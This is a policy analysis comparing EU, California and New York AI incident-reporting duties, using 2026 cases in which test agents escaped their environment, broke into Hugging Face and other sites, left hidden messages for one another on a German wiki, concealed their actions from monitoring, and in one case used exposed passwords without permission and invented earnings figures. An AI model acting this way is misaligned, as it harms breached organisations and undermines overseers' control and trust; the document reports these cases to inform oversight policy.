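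Even after December 2027, the duty will at first apply to very few systems. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, including new copies of the same model, unless their design changes significantly afterward. A company that starts selling a hiring program in 2026 could still be selling it in 2030 without having to report serious incidents under Article 73, provided it does not significantly change the design. Providers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

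The exemption spares companies from redesigning products they sold lawfully, which is reasonable for rules about design. It makes less sense for incident reporting, because a provider can report a failure without redesigning the system. The exemption could also discourage repairs, because a fix that requires a significant redesign brings the system under the Act.

The guidance is late too. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and consulted on it until 7 November, according to its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025). The draft had blank spaces where examples should have been. Later that November the Commission listed the guidance among documents under preparation, and by early December 2026 it had apparently not published a final version. The thresholds above, including the 5% rule for property, could therefore change.

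### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

The second duty, in Article 55(1)(c), has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of the most capable models to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later.

The article sets no reporting deadline in days. It also relies on a definition of "serious incident" that refers to AI systems, although the duty concerns models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, fills both gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, but Meta refused. A company that has not signed has the same legal duty but must show in some other way that it complies.

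The Code sets its first deadlines by type of event. They mostly match those of Article 73, but it adds cybersecurity breaches.

| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Most capable models, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
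| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the days run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company does not need proof that the model caused the harm, since a reasonable suspicion is enough. It then reports in stages:

1. The first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the model, the chain of events as far as the company knows it, and what the company has done or thinks the authorities should do.
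2. While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks.
3. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it sends a final report with a root-cause analysis. This covers the inputs that the model received, the outputs that led to the harm, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around.

The company must also look for incidents that nobody has reported to it. The Code suggests checking sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. An entry in the AI Incident Database could therefore make a company aware of an incident and start the period it has to report it. This use of public databases does not depend on their incident counts.

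Near misses come up only at the end, when a company gives its full account of a serious incident. That account should include related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. Suppose an AI agent tries 40 times to break out of a test network and succeeds on the 41st attempt, seriously damaging another company's servers. The company running the test should include the first 40 attempts in its report on the 41st. If it had noticed the pattern after 20 attempts and stopped the test, it would not have had to report anything, and other developers would not have learned that their agents might try the same thing.

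Reporting under the Code does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. The same is true of reports by American device makers, but pilots have much stronger protection, because the FAA waives the penalty for many of the mistakes they report. The AI Office can still investigate what a report reveals. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently.

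It is less clear how much the Code binds its signatories. The July 2026 regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. A signatory that missed the five-day deadline would have broken its promise, but the AI Office would still have to show that the delay was undue.

### How the AI Office can learn of unreported incidents

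The AI Office can seek information from companies on its own initiative. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, and some covered model security and how companies monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test a model itself.

It also has several channels for outsiders. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes one for whistleblowers, who can write anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there, which removes much of the usual disadvantage of anonymous reports. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about that developer. Members of the public must give their names on a separate form, which does not cover the obligations of general-purpose model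 providers. A user who sees a chatbot cause serious harm therefore has no obvious way to report the incident to the AI Office as a breach of Article 55.

These channels depend on someone outside the company's management knowing about the failure. An open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argues that the most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. For incidents, that would mean having a record that exists whether or not anyone reports, like the radar tracks at Washington. Developers keep logs of what their agents do, but the AI Office has no routine access to them.

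The public sees little of the incident reports that companies file. Confidentiality rules bind the Commission and national authorities, and neither has to publish the reports or summaries of them. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Without the date, outsiders cannot check whether a company met its deadline. Uuk reports that the AI Office included incidents in a briefing to its advisory forum that November, so some lessons may spread through official bodies, but other developers have no right to receive them.

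### California's four categories

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
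- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

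These thresholds are very high. If an AI agent acting alone shut down a hospital chain's computers and did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, the event would apparently not fall into the second category. It would not fall into the third either, because nobody was hurt. In the EU, the same attack could qualify as serious harm to property, a serious cybersecurity breach or both.

The fourth category is broader in one respect, because it requires no harm. It is the closest either regime comes to a duty to report near misses. For example, if a developer used a model for its own programming work and found that the model had been deleting records of its actions to hide them from a monitoring program, it might have to report this even if the hidden actions were harmless. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, since otherwise companies would have to report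 their own successful tests. It is harder to decide whether a developer must report a model that unexpectedly conceals what it is doing during a test of hacking skill. The exclusion probably does not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception, but the developer still has to judge whether the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### What California does with a report

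The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, does not define discovery, so it is less clear than the EU's Code about what a company must do when it only suspects an incident.

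The 24-hour rule also applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If thieves take a model's weights and seem about to use them in an attack, the danger may be imminent, but the theft does not fall into the first category until someone is hurt.

A report needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The question about internal use is useful because developers often run their strongest models internally before outsiders can see how they behave. The section does not require a root-cause analysis, updates or a final report, although the developer may amend its first report when it learns more. A developer can comply with a page of text, which makes reporting easy but may leave the state without enough information to tell other companies what to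 fix.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the assessments are candid, the summaries could alert the state to a hazard before an incident occurs.

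Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a public records request. The office or the attorney general may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The reporting section does not waive penalties for what a report reveals or prevent a court from ordering the report's disclosure.

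From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. These incidents will be harder to anonymise than those in aviation, where thousands of airline pilots fly similar routes. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a few technical details might identify one. The office may therefore have to leave out the details that other developers need. A report of no incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because so few events meet the definition.

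In California, a large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum would be €300 million. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected fine for concealing an incident is at most $10,000 in California and €3 million in the EU. The California fine alone gives such a company little reason to report, and the damage to its reputation if someone exposed the concealment is probably a stronger one.

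### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter deadline. Large developers must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

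The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined reportable incidents more broadly. It covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, even if no one was injured, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's. The similarity makes compliance easier, but it also means that New York's act repeats the gaps in California's.

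Illinois's SB 315 likewise requires developers to report critical safety incidents. A developer operating nationwide may therefore have to report the same event to several states. If it discovers and confirms an incident on a Monday morning, its report is due in New York that Thursday morning and in California on the Tuesday two weeks later. The company will probably write one report by the earliest deadline and send it to every state, if the states accept similar contents.

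US federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. Federal rules apply to particular products, such as automated vehicles and medical devices, and other laws may require a company to disclose a data breach. California's legislators anticipated a federal system by allowing the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and breaking it would also violate California law.

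### One theft under both systems

Suppose that on 8 March 2027 a developer finds that intruders have copied the weights of its newest model. The developer has signed the EU's Code, trained the model with enough computing power for California's law to apply, and sells access to it in Europe. Nobody has been hurt, and the developer does not know who has the copy.

Under the Code, the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report is due by 13 March. If the company sends it that day, the next update is due by 10 April. The reports would describe how the intruders got in, and the AI Office could ask other developers whether they had the same weakness. The deadline for the final report is less clear because it depends on when the incident is "resolved". Even after the company repairs its servers, the stolen model may remain dangerous for years because the company cannot recall a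 copied file. If "resolved" means the danger has ended, the updates could continue indefinitely. The AI Office would probably accept a final report once the company had closed the breach and finished its inquiry.

A developer that had not signed the Code could argue that it has no duty to report the theft. Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches, and copying a model leaves the original working, so the theft does not clearly amount to serious harm to property. The Commission would probably disagree, since it endorsed the Code. The duty to report a harmless theft therefore rests partly on a voluntary document.

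In California, the theft does not fit the first category unless it results in a death or injury. It does not fit the second because no catastrophic risk has materialised, however valuable the weights are. The developer can report the theft voluntarily but apparently does not have to.

| What happens | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders try to copy the weights and fail | No report for a blocked attempt; it may appear as a near miss in a later report | No report |
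| Intruders copy the weights, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | Apparently no report |
| Someone uses the stolen model to injure people | Further report, within 10 or 15 days | Report within 15 days of discovery |
| The model deceives its monitors and copies its own weights, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | Probably a report, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

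The third row shows the weakest point of California's approach. The theft becomes reportable only when it is too late to prevent the injury, and the developer may not discover that it now has a duty to report. If a customer uses the model on the developer's own servers, the developer can search its records for the conversation that led to an attack, but it has no records of what a thief does with the model on other computers. Nobody may connect the victim with the theft unless investigators recover the model or the attacker boasts about using it.

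If a state emergency office knew about a software theft, it could warn other developers about the method of attack and ask federal investigators for help. There is still an argument for California's narrower rule, since the office might do little with such a report and a spy could steal the copy in its database. The office could address the second concern by limiting what the initial report contains.

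### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who reports | What | When | To whom | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little practical effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | The four harms in Article 3(49) | At once; at most 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Authorities and the Commission, in confidence |
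| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same authorities, in confidence |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | State officials and agencies they share it with; anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
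| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | That office, which also issues yearly reports |

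## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the reporting duties

The first real test of these duties came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. By mid-September the public had also learned of break-ins by Anthropic's models and of two more episodes involving OpenAI's agents. The public learned little of this through the reporting laws. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, people found out from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies, and the developers' own announcements.

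### How the Hugging Face incident came out

Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and then resumes its tests |
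| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

When Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, it did not know whose agent it was. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the company's statement described the model as still unknown. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but had not connected them with the attack. The reporting deadline in the EU's Code of Practice had not started either, because it runs from when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. GovAI wants more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, which could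 have shortened the delay.

OpenAI told the public about its incident a day after it made the connection. European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Code would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report.

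The company handled the signs from late May much less well. One of its teams had seen agents doing some of the things that later led to the break-in. But OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. They repaired the faults they knew about and the tests resumed. Before the Three Mile Island accident, a warning inside Babcock & Wilcox had similarly failed to reach the right people. A legal duty to report near misses might have helped in May, but only if the team had recognised that what it saw was a near miss and written it up.

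The first public account left a lot out. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the event "a significant security incident". Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing pressure for a fuller explanation. Helen Toner, who heads CSET, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also got into accounts at four other online services during the incident, and into a few more during other tests. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report at about the same time, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after its first announcement.

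### Anthropic's search of its old tests

On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. It found the break-ins by reviewing old test runs, more than 140,000 of them according to Stegmüller (*Hugging-Face-Hack*).

Like a search of patients' notes, Anthropic's review could find events that nobody had noticed or reported at the time. It found three breached organisations in 140,000 runs, and such a denominator is rare for AI incidents. Another developer could search its own tests in the same way and compare the results, if the tests were similar enough. The figures do not measure how often Claude breaks into systems in ordinary use, because the runs were tests of hacking skill.

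The law does little to encourage developers to search their old test logs, since a developer that never reads them may have nothing to report. A regulator could require every developer to search its test records regularly and penalise those that do not, instead of punishing Anthropic for reporting late.

### Why California did not require a report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that American state laws probably did not oblige OpenAI to tell anyone. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and the break-in injured nobody, which rules out three of the four categories. That leaves the category for models that deceive their developers, which has three conditions:

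1. The model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The agents certainly got around the controls, but in July outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
2. This happened outside a test designed to elicit such deception. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment.
3. The deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

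Later evidence strengthens the case for a duty to report. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the agent did try to hide its actions. In August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. After that statement, the company would have some trouble arguing that the incident revealed no increase in risk. GovAI reports that California officials nevertheless said the incident did not meet the threshold. Their reading is defensible because the law sets a high bar for a catastrophe, but it means that the state's reporting system had no required role in one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

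A report may also be due before the incident is fully understood. If the law had applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks before it published its findings. Arnold and Llerena object that developers may not be able to tell whether an event involved deception, or showed a greater risk, until someone has investigated it. The duty to report should therefore apply early enough to prompt that investigation.

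A compulsory report would also have been very short. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the breach went undetected and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. OpenAI answered the last question in August by describing what its team had noticed in May, which California's law would not have required it to mention.

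They propose a wider reporting duty with light paperwork. Developers would report model thefts and losses of control even when nobody was hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or weak security. Only the most serious events would need a rapid report. For others, a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had dealt with the emergency. Agencies would get the power to adjust the rules and demand more information. They also want states to share what they learn with the federal government and allied countries, since a state office can do little about a national security risk by itself.

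Much of this is sensible, but regulators should be careful with Arnold and Llerena's suggestion that some events may become less important to report once their dynamics are thoroughly understood. The FDA used similar reasoning when it moved reports of familiar device faults into a database that surgeons could not see. If regulators stop asking for individual reports of a well-known failure, they should at least publish how often it happens.

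### Why the European duty may not cover the next case

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The argument that OpenAI had to report is fairly strong. An attack on another company fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI had signed the Code. But the Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and Stegmüller describes a dispute over whether the Act covers such tests at all. The agents mainly responsible for the break-in ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part, which makes it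 easier to argue that the Act applied. If only the prototype had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting, even though the attack on Hugging Face would have been much the same.

Incidents that involve many agents may also be hard to fit into the rules. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) warned in January that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems assumes that one system causes one event. Their examples include pricing programs at German petrol stations that reacted to one another and raised prices without any explicit agreement. The guidance does not govern general-purpose models, but the reporting duties for those models and for high-risk systems use the same definition of a serious incident. If a thousand agents each do something trivial to the same website, a developer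 that examines them one by one may find nothing to report.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the AI Office had sent requests for further information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that linked the requests to the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents and said the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests may be less closely connected to the incidents than this suggests, because the Commission had already sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September, and some of those requests covered the same topics.

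### Two episodes that outsiders exposed

On 4 September a group of researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Between 11 May and 2 July, agents used it to leave results, links and hints for other agents. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Other outlets reported about 17,000 or 18,000 posts.

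OpenAI had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* gives the company's two reasons: the activity was not a security incident, and it resembled behavior that OpenAI had already reported. The first reason is doubtful, since the researchers found that some agents had tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The second is a poor reason for silence, because a series of similar failures can precede a serious accident, as stuck valves did before Three Mile Island.

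A week later, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

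News reports disagree about whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki episode. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, from 7 September, says it did. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, assumed OpenAI had filed a report and asked why it would report something the law probably did not cover. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki episode.

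The disagreement probably comes from a press briefing. When reporters asked about the wiki, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission was aware of the incident and had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. In the words Swissinfo quotes, he did not specify which incident the report covered. He may have meant the Hugging Face report, and reporters may have assumed that he meant the wiki. Euractiv's account is therefore more likely to be right, but this is not certain. If the Commission published at least the date and subject of each report, the public could tell which incidents had been reported.

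| Episode | Who first made it public | Formal report to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| Three companies breached in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Commission informed before publication; whether formally is unclear |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Probably not |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | No |

OpenAI may not have broken the law by keeping quiet about the last two. Hennis points out that nobody died because of the wiki, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant website full of agents' messages is far from serious harm to property. Constantin (2026) likewise finds, in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, that the incident does not fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. The Code asks developers to consider near misses when they reassess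 their models' risks, as Hennis notes, but not to report each one to the AI Office.

The table cannot show what share of incidents developers report. Outsiders found the wiki because the agents had written on a public website, and the researchers could rebuild the deleted pages from the site's edit history. If the agents had used a private server, the public would probably not have heard about the incident. The AI Office could usefully watch public websites for such activity instead of leaving this to developers.

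### Six days for the outside investigators

OpenAI led the investigation into its own incident. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check what the agents had done, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the work. OpenAI also brought in two nonprofits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. They had six days for their review, on terms set by OpenAI, and published their own report the same day as OpenAI's.

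This was more outside scrutiny than any law required. GovAI credits the voluntary investigations of the year's incidents with identifying concrete lessons, but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. OpenAI says METR and Redwood examined the models' behavior, which could help explain why the agents cheated and cooperated. But the failure to pass on the signs from May was a management failure, which OpenAI says it is still reviewing itself. By contrast, the NTSB spent a year investigating the Washington collision and examined the FAA's management as well as the aircraft.

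Evidence can also disappear before an investigator arrives. When OpenAI repaired its systems in early July, it incidentally erased the messages the agents had left for one another. Its August account quotes a message from 12 May, so it evidently kept other records, but an outside investigator might not have known what else was missing. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve.

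METR argues that root-cause investigations should be routine. If outsiders investigate only after a scandal, they learn only about failures that happen to become public. Regular investigations of smaller events could show whether the same weakness recurs. They would also make each investigation less embarrassing, since being investigated would no longer imply that something terrible had happened. GovAI would go further and make independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

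Developers have since given some evaluators longer-term access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

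An evaluator inside OpenAI with access to both teams could have told the people handling the July outage what their colleagues had seen in May. Embedded evaluators are therefore a promising source of information about unreported incidents. But they have less authority and independence than the bank examiners they are compared to. Bank examiners work for the government, which decides where to send them and can act on what they find. METR's staff cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and the companies chose their evaluators themselves.

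### OpenAI's rules for disclosing misbehavior

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six new incident reports. Misalignment here means behavior inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it could report several cases together.

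Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case and ask the company to publish it. The safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it, and they assign it to one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
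| Large investigation | None |

OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the third track, which is for complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations. The wiki and RubyGems episodes also involved other people's websites, so they might have gone there too. The framework therefore sets the firmest targets for the least serious events. OpenAI has good reasons not to rush a complicated inquiry, but it could promise a short first notice within a few days and take longer over the full account. The draft rules for SAFE, the industry's proposed exchange, follow roughly this pattern.

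The framework is most useful for near misses, which the laws mostly ignore. In one of the six cases, a model searched for exposed passwords to online services and used them without permission to look for a company's earnings. When that failed, it invented the figures. In another, agents shared files through a public website although their instructions allowed only local files. Other developers can read these accounts and check whether their own agents do the same, much as pilots can learn from NASA's newsletter. OpenAI warns that the cases do not show how often misalignment happens.

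OpenAI still chooses what to publish. It described the six reports as an initial set rather than a full account of the cases it knew about. The oldest event dated from October 2025, almost a year earlier. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company responds to critical safety incidents, including reporting them to outside bodies. An employee whose case OpenAI decides not to publish could still write to the AI Office's whistleblower inbox, but only if the case might involve a breach of European law.

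Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Leading developers had agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how companies used the agreement unclear. OpenAI's framework at least produces something that outsiders can read. The company hopes others will adopt similar standards and says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

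### California sues

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, citing more than 80 incidents. As with Tesla's crash reports, the number does not show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than its competitors'. The total also depends on whether a case like the German wiki counts as one incident or thousands.

Such a lawsuit may discourage developers from disclosing incidents, depending on where the state got its examples. If most came from OpenAI's own disclosures, a lawyer at another company would have good reason to advise against publishing any. If most came from outside researchers, victims or former employees, developers would have little reason to keep quiet, because silence would not have protected OpenAI.

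There is also a good case for suing developers. Incident reports reveal poor safeguards, but they do not make anyone liable for them. California's reporting law penalizes a large developer for hiding an incident, but the penalty is too small to change how it runs its tests. If nobody could sue over the harm itself, a developer could keep letting its agents break into other companies as long as it reported each case promptly and honestly.

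Kaplow and Shavell's discount for those who come forward could encourage developers to report incidents while still penalizing them. A developer that reported an incident promptly would pay a smaller penalty than one that hid it, but the penalty would still be large enough to keep poor safeguards expensive.

A reduced penalty from the state would not stop victims from suing, however. Bot Mutiny's list of developments involving OpenAI's agents already includes a Hugging Face lawsuit, so incident reports may also need some protection in court.

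GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbors, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. These could have the same limit as the FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots, which does not cover accidents. Under that limit, OpenAI could have reported its agents' unauthorised messages in May without penalty, but could still have been penalised for the break-in at Hugging Face. The wiki incident would be harder to classify, because the agents filled someone else's website with thousands of pages but seem to have done little damage.
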